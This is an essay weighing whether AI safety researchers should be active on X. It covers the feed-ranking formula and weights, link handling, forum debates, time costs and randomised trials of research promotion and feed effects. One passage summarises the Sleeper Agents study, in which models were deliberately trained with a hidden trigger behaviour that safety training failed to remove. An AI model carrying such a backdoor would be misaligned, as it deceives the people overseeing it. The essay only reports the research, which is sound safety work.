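# Whether AI safety researchers should be active on X (Twitter)

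## What the question is, and how research travels on X

X is a social network where people publish short posts that anyone can read, answer or share. It was called Twitter until July 2023, nine months after Elon Musk bought the company. More AI researchers gather there than on any other public network, and they use it to announce papers, recruit, gossip and argue. AI safety researchers, whether they work on technical problems or on policy and governance, therefore have to decide whether to be active there. Some post every day, while others stay away because they think the site uses up working hours.

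"Being active on X" can mean at least four activities, each of which a person can do without the others, so advice to join or leave X is of little use unless it specifies which one it concerns. Reading the feed brings early news of papers and models but takes time and attention. Announcing finished work means summarizing a paper in a few posts, which can win readers and requires almost no reading of anyone else's posts. Doing only this, and skipping both the feed and the replies, might be called post-only use of X. Testing unfinished ideas is riskier, because a half-formed claim can draw a useful objection within the hour but can also circulate for days without its caveats. Arguing in public can influence the people watching, but it puts the researcher's temper and reputation at risk.

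Safety researchers at large labs may not be entirely free to decide how they use X, because the communications department may already limit what they can post. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a feature in the online AI publication Transformer.

### Whom a researcher might want to reach

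Other safety researchers are the easiest audience to reach without X. The field is small, and many of its members share offices, funders and friends. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, one reason safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Researchers in that position would gain little from X.

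Machine-learning researchers outside the safety field are harder to reach. Many never visit a safety forum, and Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". People who hire are a third audience, and they matter most to newcomers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it is much easier to take on someone already familiar than "a random person from the internet". Posting sensibly in public is one way for an applicant to become familiar.

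Policymakers and journalists want to know what is happening in AI and whom to call about it. The general public is by far the largest audience, but most of it is not on X.

### A small community on a shrinking network

Similarweb, a firm that estimates internet traffic, estimated that X had 125 million daily users on phones in January 2026, while Threads, Meta's rival network, had 141.5 million. According to B2B News' *Threads tops X in mobile daily users* (2026), X was still far ahead on the web, with 149.4 million visits a day against 8.9 million for Threads, and narrowly ahead on American phones. But Threads had grown by 37.8 per cent in a year, while X had shrunk by 11 per cent.

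The case for X's importance in AI has to rest on who uses it. In September 2026 Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* described a "tiny subset" of the network's users who break, debate and explain AI news there before the rest of the media catch up. The evidence is a string of examples. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang opened an account in July 2026. Researchers at Chinese labs use X to reach readers abroad, and one Anthropic researcher's resignation thread drew over 100 million views. These examples are on the list because they are striking, and a researcher posting an ordinary interpretability paper should not expect similar attention.

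Axios notes that researchers and technology figures were an influential part of Twitter long before Musk's purchase, which closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers were there largely because of how they publish. They post their papers online before peer review, because journals and conferences are too slow for them, and Twitter gave them a quick, free and public way to find readers. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a conference presents its big papers, "people have usually already seen" them on Twitter. So when the race to build ever larger models began, the people running it were already following one another. They have been slow to leave partly because a researcher who moves alone loses most of their audience.

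### How a post reaches a reader

A post goes first to the account's followers, but they may not see it. X shows each user two feeds: "For you", which an algorithm fills with posts from both followed accounts and strangers, and "Following", which leaves out the strangers. X's help page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* describes "Following" as reverse chronological, but Social Media Today reported that Musk's AI model Grok has ranked that feed too since November 2025, unless the user switches back to time order. X also began opening the app on "For you" even for people who had last closed it on "Following".

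Software builds the "For you" stream afresh each time someone asks for it. In the documentation that X (2026) released with its code, the work begins with two searches. One collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows. The other looks through everyone else's posts for those that best match the reader's past likes, replies and shares. Filters then throw out duplicates, posts the reader has already seen and posts from accounts the reader has blocked. A neural network takes each remaining post and estimates the probability that this particular reader will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

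score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of actionᵢ)

X had published this formula without the weights. On August 13, 2026 it released those too, so that people could find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach", in the company's words as quoted by Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed the values:

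| What the reader might do | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote it | 5 |
| Send it in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Click a link to an outside site | 0.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in this table multiply predicted probabilities, not actual counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. Some users misread the table and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a note the next day.

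To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a reader has a 4 per cent chance of liking a plain announcement of a paper, a 0.2 per cent chance of replying, a 0.3 per cent chance of copying the link and a 5 per cent chance of clicking through to the paper. The score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.10. A provocative post with the same chance of a like, a 3 per cent chance of a reply and a 1 per cent chance of a quote scores 0.22, more than double. But if there is also a 0.2 per cent chance that the reader presses "not interested", its score drops to about 0.13, and at 0.4 per cent it drops to 0.05, half the paper's score. So provocation raises a post's score only if few readers are likely to press "not interested". A useful paper has an advantage because colleagues copy links to it, but no term in the sum measures whether a post is true.

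After the initial scoring, X's August code multiplied the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and reduced the scores of an author's second and later posts in the same feed, to as little as a quarter of their original value. It also gave small accounts a short trial by placing some of their new posts around the fifteenth or sixteenth position in strangers' feeds, which matters to a junior researcher with 200 followers. Posts older than 48 hours, though, drop out of "For you".

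All of these numbers can go out of date. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes meant to reduce the feed's dependence on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The code released in early December still counted all three. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on that release, found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown to −55.72, and that a predicted reply between two people who follow each other now earned 20 points. X had also built a label that removes reply points from posts that fish for replies. One switch for the label is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the label was in force.

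When the company first published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that negative feedback carried a heavy weight, so readers could improve their own feeds by spending some time telling the software what they did not want. This still works, and it can help anyone who wants X to show them papers rather than arguments.

### Threads, replies and quote posts

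Researchers usually announce a paper in a thread, a chain of linked posts by one author. According to Mick's reading of the code, "For you" shows strangers only original posts, never replies or reposts. That would exclude the later posts in a thread, which are technically replies to the first. A stranger who isn't interested in the first post will probably not see the fourth, where the limitations tend to be.

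According to its help pages, X ranks replies to a post partly by whether the original author has responded, whether the reader follows the person replying, and whether that person pays for a Premium subscription. In July 2026, X further boosted replies from people the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. A careful objection from an unknown researcher can therefore easily appear below a trivial reply from a Premium subscriber.

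A quote post reaches more people than a reply. It shows someone's post, with a new comment on top, to the commenter's own followers, many of whom have never heard of the original author. A respected researcher can use one to bring a newcomer's paper to thousands of people in an afternoon. Quote posts also spread mockery, because the quoted author has no say over the comment and the new audience reads the comment before the post.

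### What happens to a post with a link

Research is published outside X, so a researcher's posts nearly always need a link. For years users believed, with good reason, that links reduced a post's reach. In 2023 Musk wrote that the algorithm tries to "optimize time spent on X", so links get less attention (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). Many people started putting the link in the first reply instead.

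X now denies that it penalises links. In April 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, called the idea "Fake news" and advised people to put the link in the post itself, with enough context to tell readers what they will find (Roboin, *X says link deboosting is a myth*, 2026). In July Musk said that X had not penalised links "for over a year" (PPC Land, *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform*, 2026). Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, replied that there may never have been a direct penalty, only indirect pressures, and that these might still exist.

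Adler's doubt looks reasonable. PPC Land found no rule against links in the code of January 2026, yet reported that posts with links got 94 per cent fewer views than comparable posts without them. Its explanation was that readers who follow a link leave X instead of staying to like or reply, and that the ranking model did not count the click itself. The August code now counts the click, but gives it a weight of 0.2, less than half that of a like, so the explanation is probably still mostly right. Buffer's *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* also finds that link posts do worse than other formats, even for Premium accounts, though Buffer sells social media tools and its advice includes paying for Premium. The December code also contains a 70 per cent cut, currently switched off, for strangers' posts that get far more link clicks than usual.

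Researchers can put the link to a paper in the post, and the post should state the main result, since most people who see the post will never open the paper.

### The other routes

Researchers can also share their work outside X, and most of the alternatives do some part of this better. arXiv, the repository where machine-learning researchers put papers before peer review, gives a paper a permanent public home, but it does not bring in readers who were not already looking or give them a place to discuss what they find. Conferences offer outside review and standing with academics, but they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

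X's strongest competitors for testing unfinished ideas, one of the four activities, are LessWrong, a forum for long posts that grew out of the rationalist community, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer credits both with detailed, good-faith discussion at a speed that traditional venues rarely match. Their weakness is their audience. Krueger has written that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident. The Alignment Forum admits only people who have earned existing members' trust, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

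Newsletters suit readers who only want to keep up with research, because an editor selects the material and there is no feed to keep them scrolling. But they are a poor way to meet people, and a researcher who starts one has to find subscribers elsewhere, quite possibly on X.

Bluesky works much as Twitter did and has attracted academics who left, but the lab employees and executives whom Axios describes post on X. Threads has a larger audience but lacks the concentration of AI specialists. LinkedIn is good for finding jobs and being found by recruiters, so it serves one of the audiences above rather well. However, it also uses software to rank posts. Voss, a blogger, cites an analysis of about 1.3 million LinkedIn posts in which a single outside link cut median reach by 18.8 per cent.

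## What researchers give as their reasons

Most of the public argument about whether AI safety researchers should use X has taken place on LessWrong and the EA Forum rather than on X. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of AI safety. People who favour using X mostly talk about whom researchers can reach there, while opponents mostly talk about its effect on the user.

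### Reasons for joining

The most obvious reason to be on X is to reach people who would never read a safety forum. Ryan Carey's EA Forum post *Longtermism ⋂ Twitter* (2020) suggested that longtermists might be underrating Twitter. Longtermists think that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, and many of them work on AI safety for that reason. Carey thought Twitter encouraged brevity, gave the best contributors more prominence than the Forum did, carried longtermist ideas to outsiders, and let longtermists read what outsiders wrote. A forum can copy the first two features but not the last two, because outsiders don't use it.

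Carey also listed drawbacks: Twitter could be addictive, it boosted political and emotional posts, old discussions were hard to find, and longtermists criticised one another's ideas less there. He expected people to keep publishing long pieces on the Forum or a blog and then share them on Twitter, which he thought was mostly fine. He wanted more effort to keep the message from becoming partisan.

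Krueger, the Montreal professor who has criticised LessWrong's overconfidence, says on his LessWrong profile that he is more active on Twitter than on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. He does not say why, and the statement is probably a few years old, since the profile still lists him at Cambridge. But it fits a post he wrote in 2023 urging safety researchers to make their work legible to existing academic communities. That goal is a good reason to post on Twitter, where other academics already are.

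Quick feedback is a weaker reason to be on X than it seems. One commenter under Carey's post found it easier to join a discussion on Twitter than on the EA Forum, where most comments are long and a two-line reaction can feel out of place. Another agreed that the Forum's bar felt far too high. A researcher on X will therefore probably hear from people who would otherwise have said nothing, but it is less clear whether their comments will be useful. A serious objection to an interpretability result usually takes several paragraphs, and Carey listed the shortage of criticism from insiders as a drawback of Twitter.

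The evidence on contacts and jobs is more concrete but anecdotal. One EA Forum writer with about 3,000 followers credited Twitter with several close friends, two job offers and an interview with the economist Bryan Caplan. The writer had never worked for an EA organisation and had no famous friends in the movement.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, treats the announcement on X almost as part of the paper in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). He suggests an explanatory diagram as a possible first figure and says it should catch people's eye as the first image in a thread. He used the first figure of his own paper on grokking (when a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones) as the lead image of its thread. He argues that an author should reduce the work to between one and three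 claims before writing anything else, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences and often stop at the abstract. Choosing those claims is also most of the work of writing a thread.

Nanda has also told newcomers that public research is their best credential, whether or not they have a prestigious PhD. This is mainly a reason to do good research and publish it, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to be on X. A thread makes people who are hiring more likely to see a paper, but it can't make a weak paper into a credential. Nanda warns authors against overclaiming for clicks, and accepts that being honest about limitations may get them less hype while earning them the respect of "the researchers who matter". He also doesn't think newcomers should worry much about keeping up with the field, since most new papers are irrelevant to them, including some that attract a lot of excitement.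 His advice therefore supports announcing papers on X but gives researchers very little reason to read the feed every day.

A few people post on X to reach the general public. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon's Anthropic resignation thread and a post by another employee set off a "ferocious news cycle". The other employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

### The argument on LessWrong

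The fullest debate began on June 8, 2024, when a LessWrong user called Bird Concept published *Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse*. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts about AI, restated the proposal in a comment, writing that LessWrong readers should open Twitter accounts, answer bad arguments about AI in the replies, and occasionally write Community Notes. These are short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts, and X displays them only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

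The proposal concerned public argument, the riskiest of the four ways of being active on X. Bird Concept defended it in *All of Bird Concept's Comments + Replies*, saying that the opposing arguments were often poor enough for an ordinary LessWrong reader to answer. Bird Concept also believed that some particularly influential people were following the discussion on Twitter. If so, a good reply might matter even if few people saw it.

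Nate Showell, in *All of Nate Showell's Comments + Replies*, advised against using Twitter at all. Showell objected that users get into a fast loop of seeking approval, and that regular readers start to think the way people post. Their thoughts become short, vague and reactive, and they pay more attention to status. They also become "conflict-theoretic", treating disagreements that might be honest mistakes as fights between camps. Showell argued that alignment researchers should be the last people to take this risk because they depend on careful thinking more than almost anyone.

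Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, agreed, at least for himself. He did not post on Twitter and had blocked it for more than half of the previous two years. When he looked up people he respected, he often found them arguing against positions that did not interest them, with opponents who seemed to have chosen their views for political reasons. This complaint is more specific than Showell's and perhaps more worrying, because a researcher can be polite and accurate on X and still let strangers choose which questions to think about.

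Others thought the danger was manageable. Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, did not expect Twitter to affect him much. The user mako yass thought people would be fine if Twitter was not the centre of their social lives and they ignored its usual habits by writing at length, reposting old material and staying courteous when opponents were nasty. Onlookers would then see who was being reasonable. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. A commenter under Carey's post had found it difficult to stay gracious on Twitter while feeling under attack, and the people most eager to argue there may not be the most patient.

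Bird Concept replied that Showell's numbers were wrong, because only a small proportion of LessWrong's readers were alignment researchers, and many of the rest were already on Twitter or had idle time that they would not have spent on anything important. This is a good defence of the original proposal, which was addressed to all of LessWrong, but it effectively concedes Showell's point about alignment researchers.

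Showell replied that the main concern was Twitter's effect on habits of thought, not time. Non-researchers would suffer this effect too, and Showell thought influence on Twitter was very unlikely to be worth it. A user called trevor asked for more detail or a source, but Showell gave neither. The claim is plausible, and many people who have used the site will recognise the description. But it is one person's account of how other people's minds change, with no estimate of how much they change or for how long.

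lc, in *lc's shortform*, offers something closer to a case. Having given up the site, lc argued that nobody can use it in the normal way and also be properly sceptical of each post. The example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the most earnest truth-seekers lc had found there. Yudkowsky still reposted claims from outside his field that were badly misleading or simply false, according to lc, who thought he would probably see the problem if someone made him stop and consider each one. If that is right, intelligence and good intentions are not much protection. But the errors lc describes all come from reading the feed and passing things on. A researcher who only announces papers has no occasion to make them.

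### Writing elsewhere and posting the result

In the LessWrong debate, a user called ryan_b asked about people who do their thinking and writing offline and use Twitter only to post the result, and suggested that a separate account used only for AI would make this easier. Showell, the strictest critic in the discussion, granted that this was "not as bad" as using Twitter in general, because it lacked the rapid back-and-forth of rewards.

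Another commenter, who stayed off Twitter for Showell's reasons, thought policy people did not have to go to great lengths to avoid it and should use discretion. That seems right, because someone who works on legislation may need to know what a senator or lab executive posted the same day, which is almost never true of someone who studies the internals of neural networks.

Bird Concept pointed out that sharing finished work on Twitter takes little effort, but that it is easier to get noticed by replying in existing discussions than to build a following from nothing with one's own posts. So a junior researcher who only posts four threads a year and never talks to anyone may have very few readers. The simplest remedy is to ask a well-known co-author or the lab's own account to share the thread.

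It also takes some discipline. A researcher who posts a thread and then checks the likes every ten minutes is back in the loop Showell described, even without reading anyone else's posts. Coming back once the next day to answer real questions would avoid most of that.

### What it costs in hours

Showell set the question of time aside, but it deserves more attention for a full-time researcher. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher works 230 days a year and that a good thread takes two hours to write.

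| Use of X (invented figures) | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Four threads | 8 |
| Four threads, with an hour of answering questions after each | 12 |
| The same, with 20 minutes of reading a week for 46 weeks | 27 |
| No posting, but 45 minutes of reading every working day | 172 |

Daily reading takes 172 hours, which is more than four working weeks and more than 20 times as long as writing the threads. Bird Concept's point about idle time reduces the amount of research time lost, since some of those minutes would otherwise have gone on the news or a coffee break. But even if only a third of the reading displaced research, about 57 hours would be lost, seven times as many as the threads take, so the objection that X takes too much time applies mainly to reading it.

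The 45 minutes would be too low an estimate for some people. One commenter under Carey's post could not limit their time on Twitter and Facebook, and had to block both sites completely to get any work done. They felt awful about missing good discussions and worried about what would happen to people like them as more of the movement's conversation moved to social media. A researcher with the same difficulty should probably give the finished thread to a colleague to post.

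Posting can also waste time. An EA Forum user described spending a couple of hours on posts about something that seemed really interesting, getting almost no response, and concluding that the time was wasted. Someone replied that engagement is a lottery, and that people should post when they have something important to report but not set aside hours for it. Posting four threads a year, each announcing a finished paper, would fit that advice.

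Trazzi applied similar arithmetic to the original proposal. If 100 people each spent ten minutes a day answering bad arguments, they would use more than 16 hours of productive time daily. Over 230 days, that adds up to roughly 3,800 hours, or two people working full time. A viral post with 100 comments might get ten more as a result, and a less popular post one or two. Trazzi doubted that the replies would change many minds, because most people who click on bad arguments about AI have already taken a side. He still thought the proposal was worth trying, especially in versions that take less time.

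Bird Concept proposed a small test in which 30 people would each write ten comments and like ten others, provided all 30 signed up. At least three people offered to join. Writing two full-time salaries' worth of replies looks like a poor use of research time, but it might be a good use of other people's spare time.

### The fear of being misread

Some researchers worry less about how X will affect them than about its users misreading their results. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers published the Sleeper Agents paper, for which they deliberately trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. They found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the models had become deceptive on their own. But Ethan Perez, a co-author, replied to this worry in 2024 that he had seen almost no cases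 of this misreading.

That is only partly reassuring. Authors mostly see responses from people who follow them or address them directly, so they can miss a misreading that spreads among other people. This was also only one paper, and it came from a lab with the staff to explain it carefully.

Clear writing does less to prevent hostile misreading. One commenter on Carey's post feared that someone who disliked longtermism could repost any careless sentence with a misleading comment, set off a pile-on and distort discussion of the subject for quite some time. The commenter thought a code of conduct would not help, because people who want to misinterpret something will do so, but called these thoughts "hot-takes" and hoped they were mistaken. Carey later added a counterpoint from the essayist Tanner Greer, who thought Twitter was turning public debate into a brawl. Greer had described how a post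 written for one group becomes, for several other groups, the standard example of what is wrong with the first group.

Reposting carries its own risk. One former OpenAI employee reposted a single message from a provocative political account and later had to answer questions on LessWrong about the account's other posts, an exchange the employee came to regard as fairly unproductive and time-consuming. Another of Carey's commenters suggested that people share what strikes them as novel or interesting, so their reposts make them seem more controversial than their conversation would.

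Even without hostility or carelessness, a complicated idea may lose too much when it is shortened for a feed. The EA Forum post *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA* argues this from its author's experience marketing technology products, where the main rule was to remove anything that slowed the user down. The author points out that careful reasoning about risk requires people to slow down and distrust their first reaction. This is the best objection to post-only use, though it applies equally to other kinds of use. But the author is very uncertain how much outreach is worth the loss of nuance. A thread should include the most important caveat in its first post, and linking to the full paper at least lets readers find the nuance the thread leaves out.

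### Who is giving the testimony

None of these reports comes from a representative researcher. The writer with two job offers guessed that 3,000 followers was enough to rank among the top 100 EA accounts. Other people presumably posted just as diligently but got neither readers nor offers and didn't write about it. People who gained from X are also the most likely to have stayed, so they are easy to find and happy to recommend it.

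The critics are not typical either. They were writing on LessWrong, which attracts people who enjoy long, moderated arguments, and several of them did not use Twitter. Those who did not use it could explain why they stayed away, but they could not know which collaborators or readers they had missed. Someone who leaves X after years of heavy use can judge its effect on their work only slightly better. If their research then improves, the cause might be the extra time, a new job or a better project.

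Self-report is especially weak evidence on Showell's main concern. Kwa expected to be unaffected, and he may well have been right. But if lc is right that careful people repost falsehoods without noticing, a researcher's feeling that they are thinking as clearly as ever is little evidence that they are.

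## What controlled experiments found

The experiments below randomly assigned which papers got a post, which job candidates got publicity or which feed a user saw, so any later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or chance rather than from the kind of person who uses X. None of the experiments recruited AI safety researchers; the closest participants were biologists, doctors and economists. Most of the citation trials promoted their papers before Musk bought Twitter.

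### Whether a post brings citations

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial run by 11 life scientists with an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers each. Each scientist chose a journal. Roughly once a month, a coordinator drew five new articles from it at random, and the scientist posted about one but not the other four. After ten rounds, they had 110 promoted papers and 440 controls. They wrote the posts as they normally would, with a short summary, a picture and a link.

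In the five journals with daily figures, promoted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the next day, after which the effect faded. Three years later, promoted papers averaged 8.6 citations in the Web of Science database against 8.0 for the controls, a gain of 7 per cent. In Google Scholar the averages were 13.4 and 12.0, a gain of 12 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Weighting every journal equally made the evidence for a gain even weaker.

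This result is compatible with a modest benefit. Citation counts vary so much that a single famous paper can move a group's average more than any tweet could. Branch and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least 330 promoted papers to detect a true gain of 12 per cent, and 770 to detect one of 7 per cent. Even those numbers would give only about an even chance of a significant result. The published p-values imply a rough 95 per cent range for the Web of Science effect, from a loss of 15 per cent to a gain of 30 per cent. The trial therefore makes a doubling of citations very unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain that most researchers would welcome.

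The average post was displayed 2,973 times and drew 18 clicks to the paper, which is a reason to expect a small effect. If those clicks alone produced the 1.4 extra Google Scholar citations, about one visitor in 13 cited the paper, which seems like a lot. Some readers probably arrived by other routes, since the promoted papers also received about 12 more tweets each than the controls. But the control papers were on Twitter too, with an average of nearly 12 tweets each. The trial therefore measured the effect of one more post from a popular account, and a paper that nobody has mentioned might gain more from its first post.

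### Why other trials disagree

At least six other randomised trials, mostly in medicine, have tested whether promotion raises citations. Branch and colleagues review four of them, from journals of public health, cardiology, thoracic surgery and headache medicine. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports the fifth, and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports the sixth, the #TweetTheJournal study.

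| Trial | Promotion | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, 130 articles | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years, not significant |
| Cardiology, 694 articles | Twitter, plus 24 hours of free access | 12 per cent more, disputed |
| Thoracic surgery | 13 accounts posting four articles a day | Up 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, disputed |
| Headache medicine, 48 articles | Press releases, graphics, video, news and several networks | 11 to 19 per cent more after two years, depending on the database |
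| Neurosurgery, 177 articles | One post by the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years, not significant |
| #TweetTheJournal, 162 articles | Twitter/X | Median of 1 in both groups after one year |

Enthusiasts tend to cite the cardiology trial, which was run on journals of the European Society of Cardiology. Its preliminary analysis put the gain in citations at 43 per cent, but its final analysis put it at 12 per cent. Phil Davis, who writes for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, objected that the analysis ignored overdispersion, the tendency of citation counts to vary far more than the simplest statistical model for counts allows. Ignoring this variation makes noisy data look precise. Correcting for it raises the p-value from below 0.0001 to 0.17, well short of significance. Free access may also have produced some of the gain. The trial's final estimate matches Branch and colleagues'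 figure for Google Scholar, so the two teams disagree much more about how certain the effect is than about its size.

The thoracic surgery result is harder to believe. The 13 accounts had about 53,000 followers in total, or about 4,000 each, but the reported effect is far larger than in any of the other trials. Davis reanalysed the data and found no citation benefit. The surgeons stand by their study.

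The amount of promotion probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the headache trial, a full publicity campaign raised citations significantly in two of three databases. Readers may also infer that an article matters when 13 accounts post about it or a journal makes it free for a day, which they would not infer from a single post. In the neurosurgery trial, a single post did not raise visits to the article. Promoted papers averaged 587 visits over the first year, and the rest averaged 591. If the post brought in 18 people, as Branch and colleagues' posts did, the increase would have been too small to detect among nearly 600 visits.

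The results might differ for AI papers. These are usually free to read from the first day, so promotion can't increase citations by giving more people access. But many of the people who might cite an AI paper use X, whereas large science accounts typically have as many followers among the general public as among scientists, according to Branch and colleagues. A thread about a safety paper could plausibly lead to more citations than a tweet about coral reefs, but none of these trials tested that.

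### Whether promotion helps people get hired

*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 519 economists who were looking for jobs in the 2022–2023 season. Each candidate wrote a post about their main paper, and the experimenters published all the posts from one Twitter account with about 2,000 followers. They then chose some candidates at random and asked established economists in the same subfield to quote those candidates' posts. The 80 established economists who took part had a median of 13,450 followers and shared 88 per cent of the posts assigned to them, mostly in neutral language.

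| Outcome | Control group average | Difference with a quote post | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | 899 | +3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| First-round interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | −1.00 to 3.45 |
| Invitations to visit an employer | 5.4 | +1.1 | 0.06 to 2.04 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.05 to 0.87 |

Views clearly rose. Among the job outcomes in the table, only the rise in visits is statistically significant, and that result is uncertain. A fifth of the candidates did not answer the final survey. When the authors allowed for the possibility that the quote posts had influenced who answered, the range of possible effects on visits included zero. Employers were already inviting people to interviews when the quote posts appeared, which may be why interviews hardly changed.

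Women who received a quote post got 0.9 more offers than those who did not. The difference was significant, but it is one of several subgroup results. By the time of the survey, 92 per cent of both groups had a job, and the authors found no effect on salary or satisfaction. A quote post may therefore have given candidates more choice without making them more likely to get a job.

Who did the quoting seems to have mattered. Candidates assigned to highly cited economists received 2.1 more visits than those assigned to less cited ones. But candidates whose economist had relatively few followers got 3.6 more interviews than the others, possibly because these economists posted less often and their followers paid more attention. In *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary on the experiment, Rousseau (2026) takes this as a sign that not all publicity is good publicity.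 However, the experimenters matched candidates to economists by research topic, so differences between subfields could account for part of the pattern.

In the experiment, candidates from top-30 institutions gained more from a quote post than other candidates did. This is evidence against Rousseau's expectation that a larger scheme would most help candidates from less famous departments.

Nearly a third of the candidates had no Twitter account. The experimenters posted on their behalf, so a newcomer could in principle get this kind of help without using the site. The experiment also didn't test the effect of a candidate's own posting, because the control group's papers appeared on Twitter too. It does support asking a respected senior colleague to share a paper.

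Some critics called the experiment unfair, arguing that the number of jobs is fixed, so helping one candidate must hurt another. Qiu and colleagues reply that employers leave positions unfilled every year because they interview the wrong people, so better information can lead to more hires. That may be true of safety organisations too, but each candidate would presumably benefit less if everyone had a quote post.

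### What the algorithm chooses to show

Experiments on reading X have mostly dealt with politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023, with funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, shuffled them together, and asked the user about each one.

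The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary from tweet to tweet. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 SD.

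Users wanted the political tweets that the algorithm picked less than those in the time-ordered set, rating them 0.18 SD lower. But they rated the algorithm's tweets as a whole 0.06 SD higher than the time-ordered ones, which implies that it picked non-political tweets reasonably well. The algorithm may therefore suit someone who reads X only for machine-learning papers.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from tweets the user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The study had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a real feed might turn out better. Still, a safety researcher who trains the feed by pressing "not interested" could similarly lose some sensible criticism along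 with the sneers at safety researchers.

### Whether the feed changes opinions

A reaction to one tweet may fade within hours, but in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied users for about seven weeks. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it.

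The effect depended on which feed people had been using. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, for instance, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these views. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarization (dislike of people in the opposing political camp).

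Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, some users followed those activists, and those users would have kept seeing the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

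If this is right, a researcher who switches from "For you" to "Following" after years on X should also review the accounts they follow. Policy researchers have another reason for caution, because the algorithmic feed was a poor source of news, at least in 2023. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in it than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common.

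### What hostile posts do to their readers

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, left the algorithm on and changed the position of one kind of post. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts in their "For you" feed that expressed several kinds of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week either moving these posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Control groups kept their usual feeds. The experiment was first described in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

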